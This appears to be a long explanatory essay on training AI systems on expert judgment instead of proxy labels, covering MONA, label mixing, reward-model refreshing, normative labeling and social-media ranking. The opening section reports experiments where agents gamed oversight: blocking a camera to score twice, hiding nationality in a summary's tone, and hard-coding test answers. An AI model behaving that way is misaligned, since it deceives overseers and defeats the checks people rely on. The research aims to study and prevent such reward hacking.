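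The last environment was a small grid with two blocks, where the agent's task was to push one into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in, but an agent that blocked the camera's view could score with both blocks. Agents with longer optimization horizons learned to do this, while those that optimized only one step ahead did not. The team then added random errors to the approval ratings. With noisier ratings, agents had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without cheating.

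### Should overseers see the results?

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. They tested a version of outcome-based approval in the loan environment, where a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision and the result served as the approval score. The agent again cheated by putting nationality into the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to that tone.

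This conflicts with the case for outcome measures, where later results corrected the experts. But unlike the knee network, the loan agent wrote the text that determined its own result.

A more skilled overseer does not always help either. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a developer who uses a prediction market to set approval. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict that the agent will get a high score, and so raise the agent's approval for cheating.

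MONA reduces performance, though the experiments were poorly suited to measuring by how much. A MONA agent almost always earns less training reward than an ordinary one, but in these environments the ordinary agent earned its extra reward by cheating. Performance would suffer where the best strategy is one that experts don't understand. For example, when the program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. A MONA agent would have great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use the method on the systems of the time, except perhaps where even rare hidden failures were intolerable and the monitor was unreliable.

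The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding environment, a model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns a stored answer. MONA agents also still have an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. The developer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may be hard with very capable agents. The overseers in these tests were language models and formulas, and the tasks with language models had only two steps. It is not yet known whether human experts can supply good enough foresight over a long task.

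### Using experts' decisions where they agree

Many organizations already have records of years of expert decisions, usually with one expert per case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses such records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which calls a social worker should investigate, and the county gives them a model that predicts whether a child will be placed in care outside the home. That outcome is serious and depends less than others on one person's quirks, but it misses at-risk children whose families need help rather than separation.

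Their method uses the workers' decisions for some cases and the recorded outcome for the rest:

1. Train a model to predict what an expert decided in each past case.
2. Find the cases where the model gives more than 95% probability to the decision that the expert did make.
3. For each of these cases, estimate how the prediction would shift if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and repeat this for every expert. Keep the case if the influence is spread over several experts who mostly push the same way, or if nobody's influence is large enough to matter.
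4. Label the cases that remain with the expert's decision, and all other cases with the outcome.
5. Train the final model on these mixed labels.

If $\mathcal A$ is the set of cases that pass the third step, $D_i$ the expert's decision and $Y_i$ the outcome, the new label is

$$Y_i^{\mathcal A}=\begin{cases} D_i & \text{if } x_i\in\mathcal A\\ Y_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The third step is needed because organizations rarely assign cases at random. If one night-shift worker handles nearly all calls of a certain kind, a model can predict the decisions on those calls almost perfectly by learning that worker's habits.

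Mixing reduces label errors if experts match the target more often than outcomes do within $\mathcal A$. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 calls are in $\mathcal A$, where experts are right 90% of the time and outcomes 70%, and that outcomes are right 80% of the time on the other 700. Outcome labels alone give 230 errors, and mixed labels give 170. If the experts were right only 60% of the time within $\mathcal A$, mixing would raise the total to 260.

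De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested the method on real emergency-department records with simulated decisions by 20 experts. They counted patients as needing priority if they would be hospitalized, were over 65 or reported severe pain, but the outcome label recorded only hospitalization. The numbers below are the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who needs priority than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

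| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Trained on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about younger, pain-free patients who will be hospitalized; accurate on everyone else | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Wrongly turn away 72% of those younger patients; accurate on everyone else | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
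| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

In the second row, a model trained only on the experts' decisions does worse than chance, yet those decisions improve the mixed labels. They help because the simulated experts were given knowledge about age and pain that the outcome label lacked. The fourth row is more surprising because the mixed labels help slightly even though every expert is biased against women. The method filters out most of that bias because the bias isn't strong enough to make the experts' decisions near-certain.

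When every expert turns away every woman, the decisions become perfectly predictable and the method copies them. Agreement among experts doesn't reveal a bias they all share, so the method assigns its highest confidence to decisions where a bias is universal. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much mixed labels change the gap between two groups' selection rates. The gap between women and men changed by 59 percentage points in the case where the method failed, and by 10 to 21 points in the cases where it withstood bias. A large change is only grounds for suspicion, because correcting an unfair outcome label would also change the gap. For instance, a better label for the health-cost algorithm had to result in more Black patients being selected.

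The hotline data covered 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its model. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept two records out of training as further measures of risk: whether the social worker who visited found the claims substantiated, and whether the agency offered the family services. A model trained on workers' decisions prioritized both kinds of case better than the outcome model did, but was much worse at predicting placement outside the home. The model trained on mixed labels also did better than the outcome model on both extra measures, and it predicted placement about as well.

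That is useful evidence that the workers were noticing risks the placement label leaves out. But the extra measures are also partly professional judgments, made by people who may share the hotline workers' assumptions, and they exist only for calls that somebody chose to investigate. Mixing the labels left racial disparities roughly unchanged. A Black child was involved in 40.5% of all calls, compared with 48.8% of the highest-scoring quarter under the outcome model and 50.0% under mixed labels.

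Mixed labels can also fill gaps in the outcome data. If experts always dismiss a certain kind of call, nobody learns how those cases turn out, and the experts' consistent decisions are the only evidence available. The method would not help in the earlier heart-attack example, however, because doctors left 80% of the identical-looking patients untested, which is below the 95% threshold. The final model would still learn only from the tested patients.

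### Renewing the ratings during training

A reward model that stands in for an expert becomes less reliable as training produces outputs that it rates too highly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) proposes pausing training when this happens, collecting new expert reviews of the latest outputs, and updating the reward model before resuming.

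They tried this on two tasks without a clear right answer. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Each stand-in was built from the model being trained. In both cases the "expert" was a stronger language model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories, Opus 4.5 for the plans), which reviewed each output in detail and scored it.

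To establish a ceiling, Ye and Benton trained each model directly on the expert's scores for up to roughly 100,000 outputs. This raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of that gain each cheaper method recovered.

| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Stand-in updated with new written grading criteria | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert reviews | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
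| Stand-in retrained on new expert reviews | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

For stories, 35% means a gain of about 14 points and 80% a gain of about 31. New grading criteria helped little after the first update, and for the experiment plans they did no better than leaving the stand-in unchanged. Retraining the stand-in worked much better. In the runs with written criteria, the expert scored about 100 outputs every 50 training steps to detect over-optimization, and the criteria were updated only after it appeared. The retraining runs used a fixed schedule, with the stand-in retrained every 250 to 800 steps. The best results are therefore stronger evidence for regular retraining than for stopping at the right moment.

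The type of feedback the expert gave also mattered. In the story task, a stand-in that learned only from the expert's scores led to over-optimization within 200 steps of every update. Stand-ins that learned from the written reviews lasted much longer, even when they never saw the scores. A single number apparently leaves out much of what a stand-in needs to judge new kinds of output, which is a reason to ask experts to explain their verdicts.

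The reduction in reviews is large, but even the retraining runs that used the fewest needed 3,000 at the start and another 1,500 at each update. If a human editor took 20 minutes to review a story, the first batch would take 1,000 hours. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and real experts may be less consistent than a language model. Recovering 100% of the gain means only that a model scored as well with this expert as it would have if trained directly on the expert's scores. If the expert overrated a certain kind of bad story, fresh reviews would train the stand-in to overrate it too.

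## Does asking an evaluative question change what a model learns?

Expert verdicts cost more than ordinary records, so they are worth collecting only if people give different labels when asked for a verdict, a model trained on those labels behaves differently, and the people it affects are better off as a result. Each condition needs its own evidence, because a model might not learn the difference in its labels, and a change in its behavior might not help anyone.

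### Judging facts and judging rule violations

Suppose a school wants a model to enforce its dress code. It could ask labelers whether the outfit in each photograph shows a lot of skin, then have a simple program apply the code to their answers. Or it could show labelers the dress code and ask whether each outfit breaks it. If the code forbids only outfits that show a lot of skin, both methods should give the same labels.

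Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they don't. The researchers wrote four fictional codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers avoided features that require specialist knowledge or a guess about someone's intentions to judge, but kept some that vary by degree, such as whether a dog is "large".

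They took 2,000 images or comments for each code from existing datasets and recruited labelers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Twenty people labeled each item in each of two conditions:

- In the descriptive condition, labelers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. If a labeler said yes to any of them, the researchers recorded a violation.
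- In the normative condition, labelers read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes. The average excess was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. A gap of 20 points equals four labelers out of 20.

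Labelers in the two conditions gave significantly different labels for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. These figures include many easy cases, such as a photograph of someone in a buttoned-up shirt and suit jacket. Of the meals on which at least 20% of the descriptive labelers disagreed with the rest, 63% received significantly different labels.

Labelers who read the code also learned the setting, which might have changed how they saw the facts. An outfit that seems modest for a night out can seem revealing in an office. The researchers therefore repeated the descriptive condition with the setting included, asking, for example, about clothes that "could be worn in an office or school setting". The labels still differed from the verdicts. The added context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels for meals and dogs, and for comments it increased the share of items with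 significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

### Why the verdicts are more lenient

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly describing a dog is only a factual mistake, but wrongly finding a violation could harm somebody. This could work through the threshold from the heart-attack example, $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$. The threshold is 50% if a labeler thinks both kinds of error are equally bad, and 75% if she thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation. If she uses the first threshold to describe a dog and the second to judge a violation, and is 60% sure that the dog counts as large, she would say that it is large but that it doesn't break the rule.

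If this explanation is right, each verdict combines a factual estimate with a view about how bad errors would be, and Gans advises developers not to mix the two. A developer could instead train on descriptive labels and require more certainty before the system reports a violation, but would still need at least some verdicts to find the right threshold for each code, because the gap was more than twice as large for some codes as for others.

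Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers combined the descriptive answers. Suppose an item has none of the three features, and labelers wrongly tick each one 5% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong tick, and so of a false violation, is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. With a single question and the same error rate, it would be 5%. Combining the answers probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because descriptive labelers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than normative labelers did. But that comparison is imperfect, because normative labelers selected features as reasons for a verdict, and those who saw no violation had little reason to select any.

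The wording and order of the questions seem to matter less. It made no significant difference whether the question asked if an item complied with the code or if it violated the code, or whether the verdict came before or after the features. Prejudice against particular groups is also an unlikely cause, because the gaps were largest for meals and dogs.

### The effect on trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels, using ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the pictures and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They compared the models' predictions on new items with people's verdicts. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations.

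The loss of accuracy was about the same as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT improved accuracy by 2.1% when both learned from descriptive labels, while keeping ALBERT and training it on verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%. The comment results varied considerably between training runs, and the more accurate of the two models sometimes changed, so the exact ratio between these gains isn't reliable. Still, a developer who spent her whole budget on more data or a larger model could easily miss a bigger gain from changing the question annotators answer.

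These results show that the labels and the models differ. They don't show that anyone would be better off, because the test used verdicts from the same kind of labelers who supplied one of the training sets. The model trained on chronic conditions had a similar advantage in the health-cost case. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that verdicts are the right standard because such systems are meant to reproduce human judgment. That is reasonable if a school wants its code enforced as people would enforce it. But if a meal policy is meant to improve children's health, lenient verdicts might serve that purpose worse than strict descriptions.

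The labelers were also lay people applying invented rules to strangers' photographs, and their decisions affected no one. The researchers recommend repeating the study with experts and other groups. A housing inspector who sees dogs every week might have a settled idea of "large", which could shrink the gap, or she might have learned to make allowances, which could widen it.

Even so, the study gives Chang's argument against proxies some support. The descriptive questions covered every feature the rule mentioned, which made the answers a much closer proxy than hospital bills are for medical need, but they still didn't reproduce people's verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train systems for normative tasks on factual labels, but say they can't prove it because companies disclose too little about their labeling. They want developers to publish the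 questions labelers answered, and to test any system meant for normative judgments on verdicts collected for that use.

### Engagement against stated value

On social media, the usual proxy is an outcome label. A platform records how users react to posts, trains models to predict those reactions, and ranks new posts by a weighted sum of the predictions:

$$\text{score}(p)=\sum_k w_k \Pr(k \mid p)$$

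Here $p$ is a post, $k$ is a type of reaction such as a like or a reply, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that reaction. The main alternative is to ask users what they value.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking with the most recent tweets from accounts people followed, using data from 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, so they could separate the effect of the ranking from the person's own choice of accounts. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, reporting which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and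 whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about that side.

| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
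| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows show that engagement and stated value sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ones selected by Twitter's ranking, which also made them feel a little happier, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first timeline. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems at Berkeley, makes a similar point in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*. He says that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, but that engagement often correlates negatively with quality.

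Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly 20. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and readers felt less of these emotions and more happiness. It was also less partisan and contained less political hostility.

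The stated-preference timeline became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It became less hostile by dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's own. When the researchers added a small, explicit value judgment to users' ratings by breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility toward opponents fell sharply and the timeline no longer favored the reader's own side.

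The audit shows that engagement and stated preference are different labels and that ranking by them gives different timelines. It doesn't show what a trained model would do, because the simulation used people's actual answers, while a platform would have to predict answers for tweets nobody had rated. About half of the 20 tweets came from Twitter's engagement ranking, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The only evidence that people are better off is how they said they felt just after reading each tweet. "Do you want to see tweets like this?" is a question about preference, so Chang could fairly say that the audit doesn't test her proposal.

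*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the one-sidedness is inevitable. When young adults arranged their own news feeds, the results resembled the engagement-maximizing feed even less than a random order did, yet contained about as much news from across the political divide. Nearly a third of those interviewed were political independents, which may partly explain the difference from the Twitter audit.

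### Why angry replies distort the feed

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined why an engagement label goes wrong. They studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants completed a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tradition, caring and pleasure, and a language model identified which of these each post in their feeds expressed.

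The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.302, according to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026). The content that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.150 with their values. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they tended to reply to things that offended them. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but X's ranking gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, according to its technical documentation.

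Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's post about a local charity and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the post scores $0.20 + 27\times 0.005 \approx 0.34$. An infuriating post that she has a 2% chance of liking and a 3% chance of replying to scores $0.02+27\times 0.03=0.83$, so it ranks above the charity post. If every interaction other than a reply counted the same as a like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight.

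Part of the problem, then, is how X combined its outcome labels, and a developer could reduce it by changing one number. Likes already carried useful information about people's values. X may already have made such a change. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports that X's former head of product said the company had since changed how it predicts replies. According to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?*, Epstein also stressed that the study was purely observational. The study showed a mismatch between people's stated values and the output of an engagement-trained system, but it did not test a replacement.

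### Building a feed from what people say they value

Some of the same researchers had built such a replacement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the values in each post, then ranked the posts by how much weight the user gave each value. In one experiment, the weights came from a questionnaire that 141 participants completed. In another, 250 participants adjusted the weights directly and watched their own X feeds change.

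The new order was almost unrelated to the old one. Across 188 reranked feeds, the average Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06. If there are no ties, the two rankings put an average of 53% of pairs of posts in the same order. Participants could usually tell which feed reflected their values, though this became harder when they combined several values. This does not show that participants benefited, and Epstein warns in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that such feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes.

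The way developers collect people's values may also affect the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time, and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. Participants who filled in a structured form were almost evenly divided, with 33% preferring the new feed and 28% the baseline. These tests compared each method with the baseline, so they are weaker evidence that interviews beat forms than a direct comparison would be. Still, they are a reason not to assume that any evaluative question will do. They also measured which feed people liked, which may not be the one that is good for them.

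### Field experiments that measure people

To find out whether people are better off, researchers have to change real feeds and follow the users. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports experiments that did this with 1,256 X users before the 2024 American election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. In one experiment, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feed, and in another it inserted extra ones. Each had a control group with unchanged feeds.

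Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added posts that defied political stereotypes, posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, or news from 95 credible outlets.

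*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because its 2023 experiment switched users between X's algorithm and a chronological feed without ranking posts by any explicit value.

| Experiment | Length of the change | Feelings about political parties | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party | No significant change |
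| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues: five alternatives combined | About 6 months | Gap between own party and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 minutes a day |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm instead of chronological order | 7 weeks | No significant change in polarization | More engagement |

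The degrees are on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The effects are small. Stray and colleagues' overall index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, though 1.5 degrees is equivalent to about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so changing the whole feed could have a larger effect.

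Together, the experiments suggest that a ranking can reduce hostility only if it targets something specific, and that dropping the engagement label is not enough. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used different feeds and measures and ran in different years.

It is less clear that the participants were better off. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, people shown fewer hostile posts reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by almost 4) while reading, but the survey afterwards found no significant effect on their emotions. Stray and colleagues found a small rise in social trust and no significant change in well-being or knowledge of the news. Their participants also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization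 without Reducing Engagement*, the team suggests this may be because it hadn't tested its rankings on users beforehand, or because reading more about the other side is "kind of a downer". Less polarization may well be good for a country, but the researchers designed these feeds around their own values, and the people reading them seem to have had a slightly worse experience.

These experiments also do not show that ratings make better labels than descriptions. Piccardi and colleagues' model answered fairly descriptive questions, such as whether a post expressed support for partisan violence, and the people who chose the questions had judged that such posts do harm. In Stray and colleagues' study, the alternative closest to a rating used a language model to predict whether average Republicans and Democrats would both find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". On its own, it had no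 statistically significant effect on polarization, and it reduced the time people spent on X. The two alternatives with significant effects were the one that also demoted outrage and the one that added news. Outside experts' assessments helped select the news outlets but were not used to label individual posts.

All of these experiments also left the supply of posts almost unchanged. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that people learn what to post from which messages the ranking rewards. They can't learn much from a few thousand altered feeds. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. They would also have a reason to learn which phrases the ranking model wrongly scores as constructive.

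## Whose judgment is learned when experts disagree?

A developer who collects expert judgments usually hires several experts, and they won't always agree. If the experts share one standard but apply it imperfectly, a model can learn that standard from their combined ratings. If their standards differ, the developer has to decide whose judgment the model should learn.

### Nine experts and one model

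In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores of individual experts. The experts were three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry. They had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, rating them for technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need for the product, market size and competitive advantage.

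For each expert, the researchers adapted LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, using a few of that expert's scores. They tested the adapted models on 438 other proposals in total and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. Fine-tuning trained the model further on the expert's scores, while model editing made a more targeted change using a few examples and a description of the expert. The description covered the expert's professional background, either alone or with the criteria she said she used.

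| Expert | No examples | Fine-tuned | Edited, background only | Edited, background and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 31.9% | 29.0% |
| C | 2.3% | 29.1% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| D | 9.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| E | 17.5% | 21.5% | 22.8% | 19.3% |
| F | 15.3% | 27.8% | 28.2% | 27.4% |
| G | 15.0% | 31.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |
| H | 14.4% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
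| I | 14.3% | 33.7% | 38.6% | 34.3% |

Without examples, accuracy ranged from 2% to 34% across experts, so the experts differed greatly in how closely they matched the model's default behavior. But low initial accuracy did not always mean that an expert was hard to learn. Fine-tuning raised accuracy for Expert D from 9% to 46%, the highest figure for any expert.

The lowest figures probably have more to do with how the model used the scale than with the experts themselves. On a five-point scale, always guessing an expert's most common score would be right at least 20% of the time. With no examples, the model did worse than that for seven of the nine experts.

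The edited model also did much better on some dimensions than others. It matched about a third of the scores for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for need and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that the harder dimensions depend more on outside knowledge or value judgments. But market size also seems to require outside knowledge, and they list it as a subjective dimension.

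### What experts can't put into words

Adding the experts' stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, and adding their explanations of example scores also made accuracy lower for seven than with background alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that expertise is partly tacit, meaning that experts rely on experience and trade-offs they can't fully express as rules. An editor may recognize a dull opening at once but be unable to write a rule that identifies dull openings. If Lin and colleagues are right, a developer can't replace an expert's ratings with a list of her criteria.

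The evidence for this is weak, though. Some of the drops are tiny. Expert C's two editing results, for example, correspond to 10 and 9 correct answers out of 43. If the criteria made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as seven drops and one rise would occur about 7% of the time. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalizing earlier decisions. The researchers tested only one small model and one editing method, from a family of techniques that developers mostly use to change facts. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, by contrast, written reviews were more useful than scores, but the "expert" was a language model and its reviews discussed particular stories.

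About three months later, the researchers asked experts to score some proposals again. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. If they are roughly right, an expert's first score predicts her later one about as well as the better models in the table do. But no expert's score moved by more than one point, whereas the edited model was off by two or more points 42% of the time.

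### Three explanations for disagreement

Raters might disagree because of random error, which a developer can reduce by averaging independent ratings. They might agree about the facts but care about different things. Or the options might be on a par in Chang's sense (neither is better, but they are not equal), so each rater picks one without a decisive reason.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, think that why labelers disagree depends on the task. If labelers count how often a name appears in a document, there is one right answer, and any disagreement means someone made a mistake. If they decide whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Kraus and Kroll hold that such questions have no single correct label, so developers should keep the disagreement. That conclusion is stronger than their argument supports,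 since people can disagree because of their values and some of them can still be wrong, though a developer will rarely have a record that shows which ones.

The reasons for disagreement can also vary within a task. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) notes that raters agree almost perfectly on some items in a dataset but disagree on others, either because the items are ambiguous or because the raters' values or expertise differ. Attributing all the disagreement in a dataset to noise, or all of it to clashing values, will therefore be wrong for some items.

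Common rating formats make parity hard to detect. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert contrasts a five-point comparison scale that allows ties with the eight-point scale used for early versions of the chatbot Claude. The eight-point scale required raters to favor one response. Whichever scale they use, most developers reduce the comparisons to a winner and a loser.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each scenario, choosing the better of two actions or "neutral" if neither was distinctly preferable. They chose "neutral" 7% of the time. In the main analysis, the researchers counted each neutral answer as half a vote for each action. Ten neutral answers therefore produce the same result as a five-to-five split, even though the neutral answers might indicate parity between the actions and the split might indicate a clash of values.

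A developer could try to separate the explanations by asking the same raters again, and by slightly improving one of the options.

| Explanation | The same rater, asked again | One option slightly improved |
|---|---|---|
| Random error about nearly equal options | Often changes her answer | More raters choose the improved option |
| Different values | Usually gives the same answer | Few raters change sides |
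| Parity | May change her answer | Few raters change sides |

These tests can mislead too. If random errors are large, a small improvement will barely affect the votes, and the results will look like parity.

### Five ratings of one proposal

Suppose five experts rate a proposal 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The developer can train on the mean, the majority or the full distribution.

| Label | What the model learns to predict | What the label leaves out |
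|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | That the experts were split |
| Majority | 5 | That two of them gave the lowest score |
| Distribution | 40% chance of a 1, 60% chance of a 5 | Who gave which score, and why |

Suppose three of five experts rate a proposal 5 and the other two rate it 1. The mean is 3.4, which is far from any expert's rating. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 have the same mean, so a model trained on means would learn to treat a sharply disputed proposal like one that all five experts find mediocre. The majority label is 5, the same as if all five experts had rated the proposal 5.

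If the disagreement is random error, the best label depends on the type of error. The mean works well when errors are small and balanced. If two experts misread the scale and entered 1 when they meant 5, the majority label is still correct but the mean is badly off. If the experts have different values, the mean and the majority label both hide that difference, which is what the developer most needs to know. Ratings of single options also can't reveal parity, because parity is a relation between two options.

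The choice of label can also change which proposal wins. Suppose all five experts rate a second proposal 4. It has the higher mean rating, 4 to 3.4. But the first proposal wins by majority label and in a head-to-head vote, because three of the five experts rate it higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% share of the votes puts the first proposal about 0.41 points ahead. A system trained to find the highest score would then choose it every time, although two experts gave it the lowest possible rating.

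A model trained on the full distribution of expert ratings leaves this choice open. A funder could later decide to reject any proposal that more than 30% of experts would rate 1, and could change that rule without retraining the model. This resembles Gans's advice to predict first and apply preferences afterwards, except that the model predicts experts' ratings rather than the proposal's outcome.

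Five experts are too few to reliably measure how expert opinion splits. If 60% of the wider pool favor the proposal and 40% would give it the lowest score, most of a new panel of five would give it the lowest score about 32% of the time. The developer can still learn the distribution by training on many similar proposals, but any single panel is weak evidence of it.

### Why no voting rule settles the matter

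Social choice theory studies how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Suppose three doctors rank three patients by their need for extra care:

- Doctor 1 ranks them Ana, Ben, Carla.
- Doctor 2 ranks them Ben, Carla, Ana.
- Doctor 3 ranks them Carla, Ana, Ben.

Two of the three doctors put Ana above Ben, two put Ben above Carla, and two put Carla above Ana. Each doctor's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model fitted to all nine comparisons would give the patients equal scores and predict an even split on every pair, although the doctors split two to one on each.

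In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet three modest conditions for every possible set of rankings. The conditions are that the rule respects unanimous preferences, that no one person dictates the result, and that the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Lambert draws on this result to question whether one reward score can represent many people's preferences. He also co-wrote a 2024 position paper arguing that social choice theory should guide how developers combine diverse feedback.

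Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every rule is equally bad, or that a panel will often prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It applies to rankings, so a developer can avoid it by averaging numerical ratings instead. But averaging treats one doctor's 5 as equal to another's, and it gives a doctor who uses the whole scale more influence than one who only gives 3s and 4s.

Training on pairwise comparisons applies a voting rule, even if nobody chose one. The usual loss adds up comparisons, so a rater who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who labels 100. A developer may have good reasons to weight raters unequally, but how much time each rater had available is not a good reason.

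### Can demographics stand in for values?

A developer could predict how different people would judge a case instead of combining their judgments into one score. A convenient method is to tell the model each rater's demographics, such as age, sex and race, and treat these as proxies for the rater's values.

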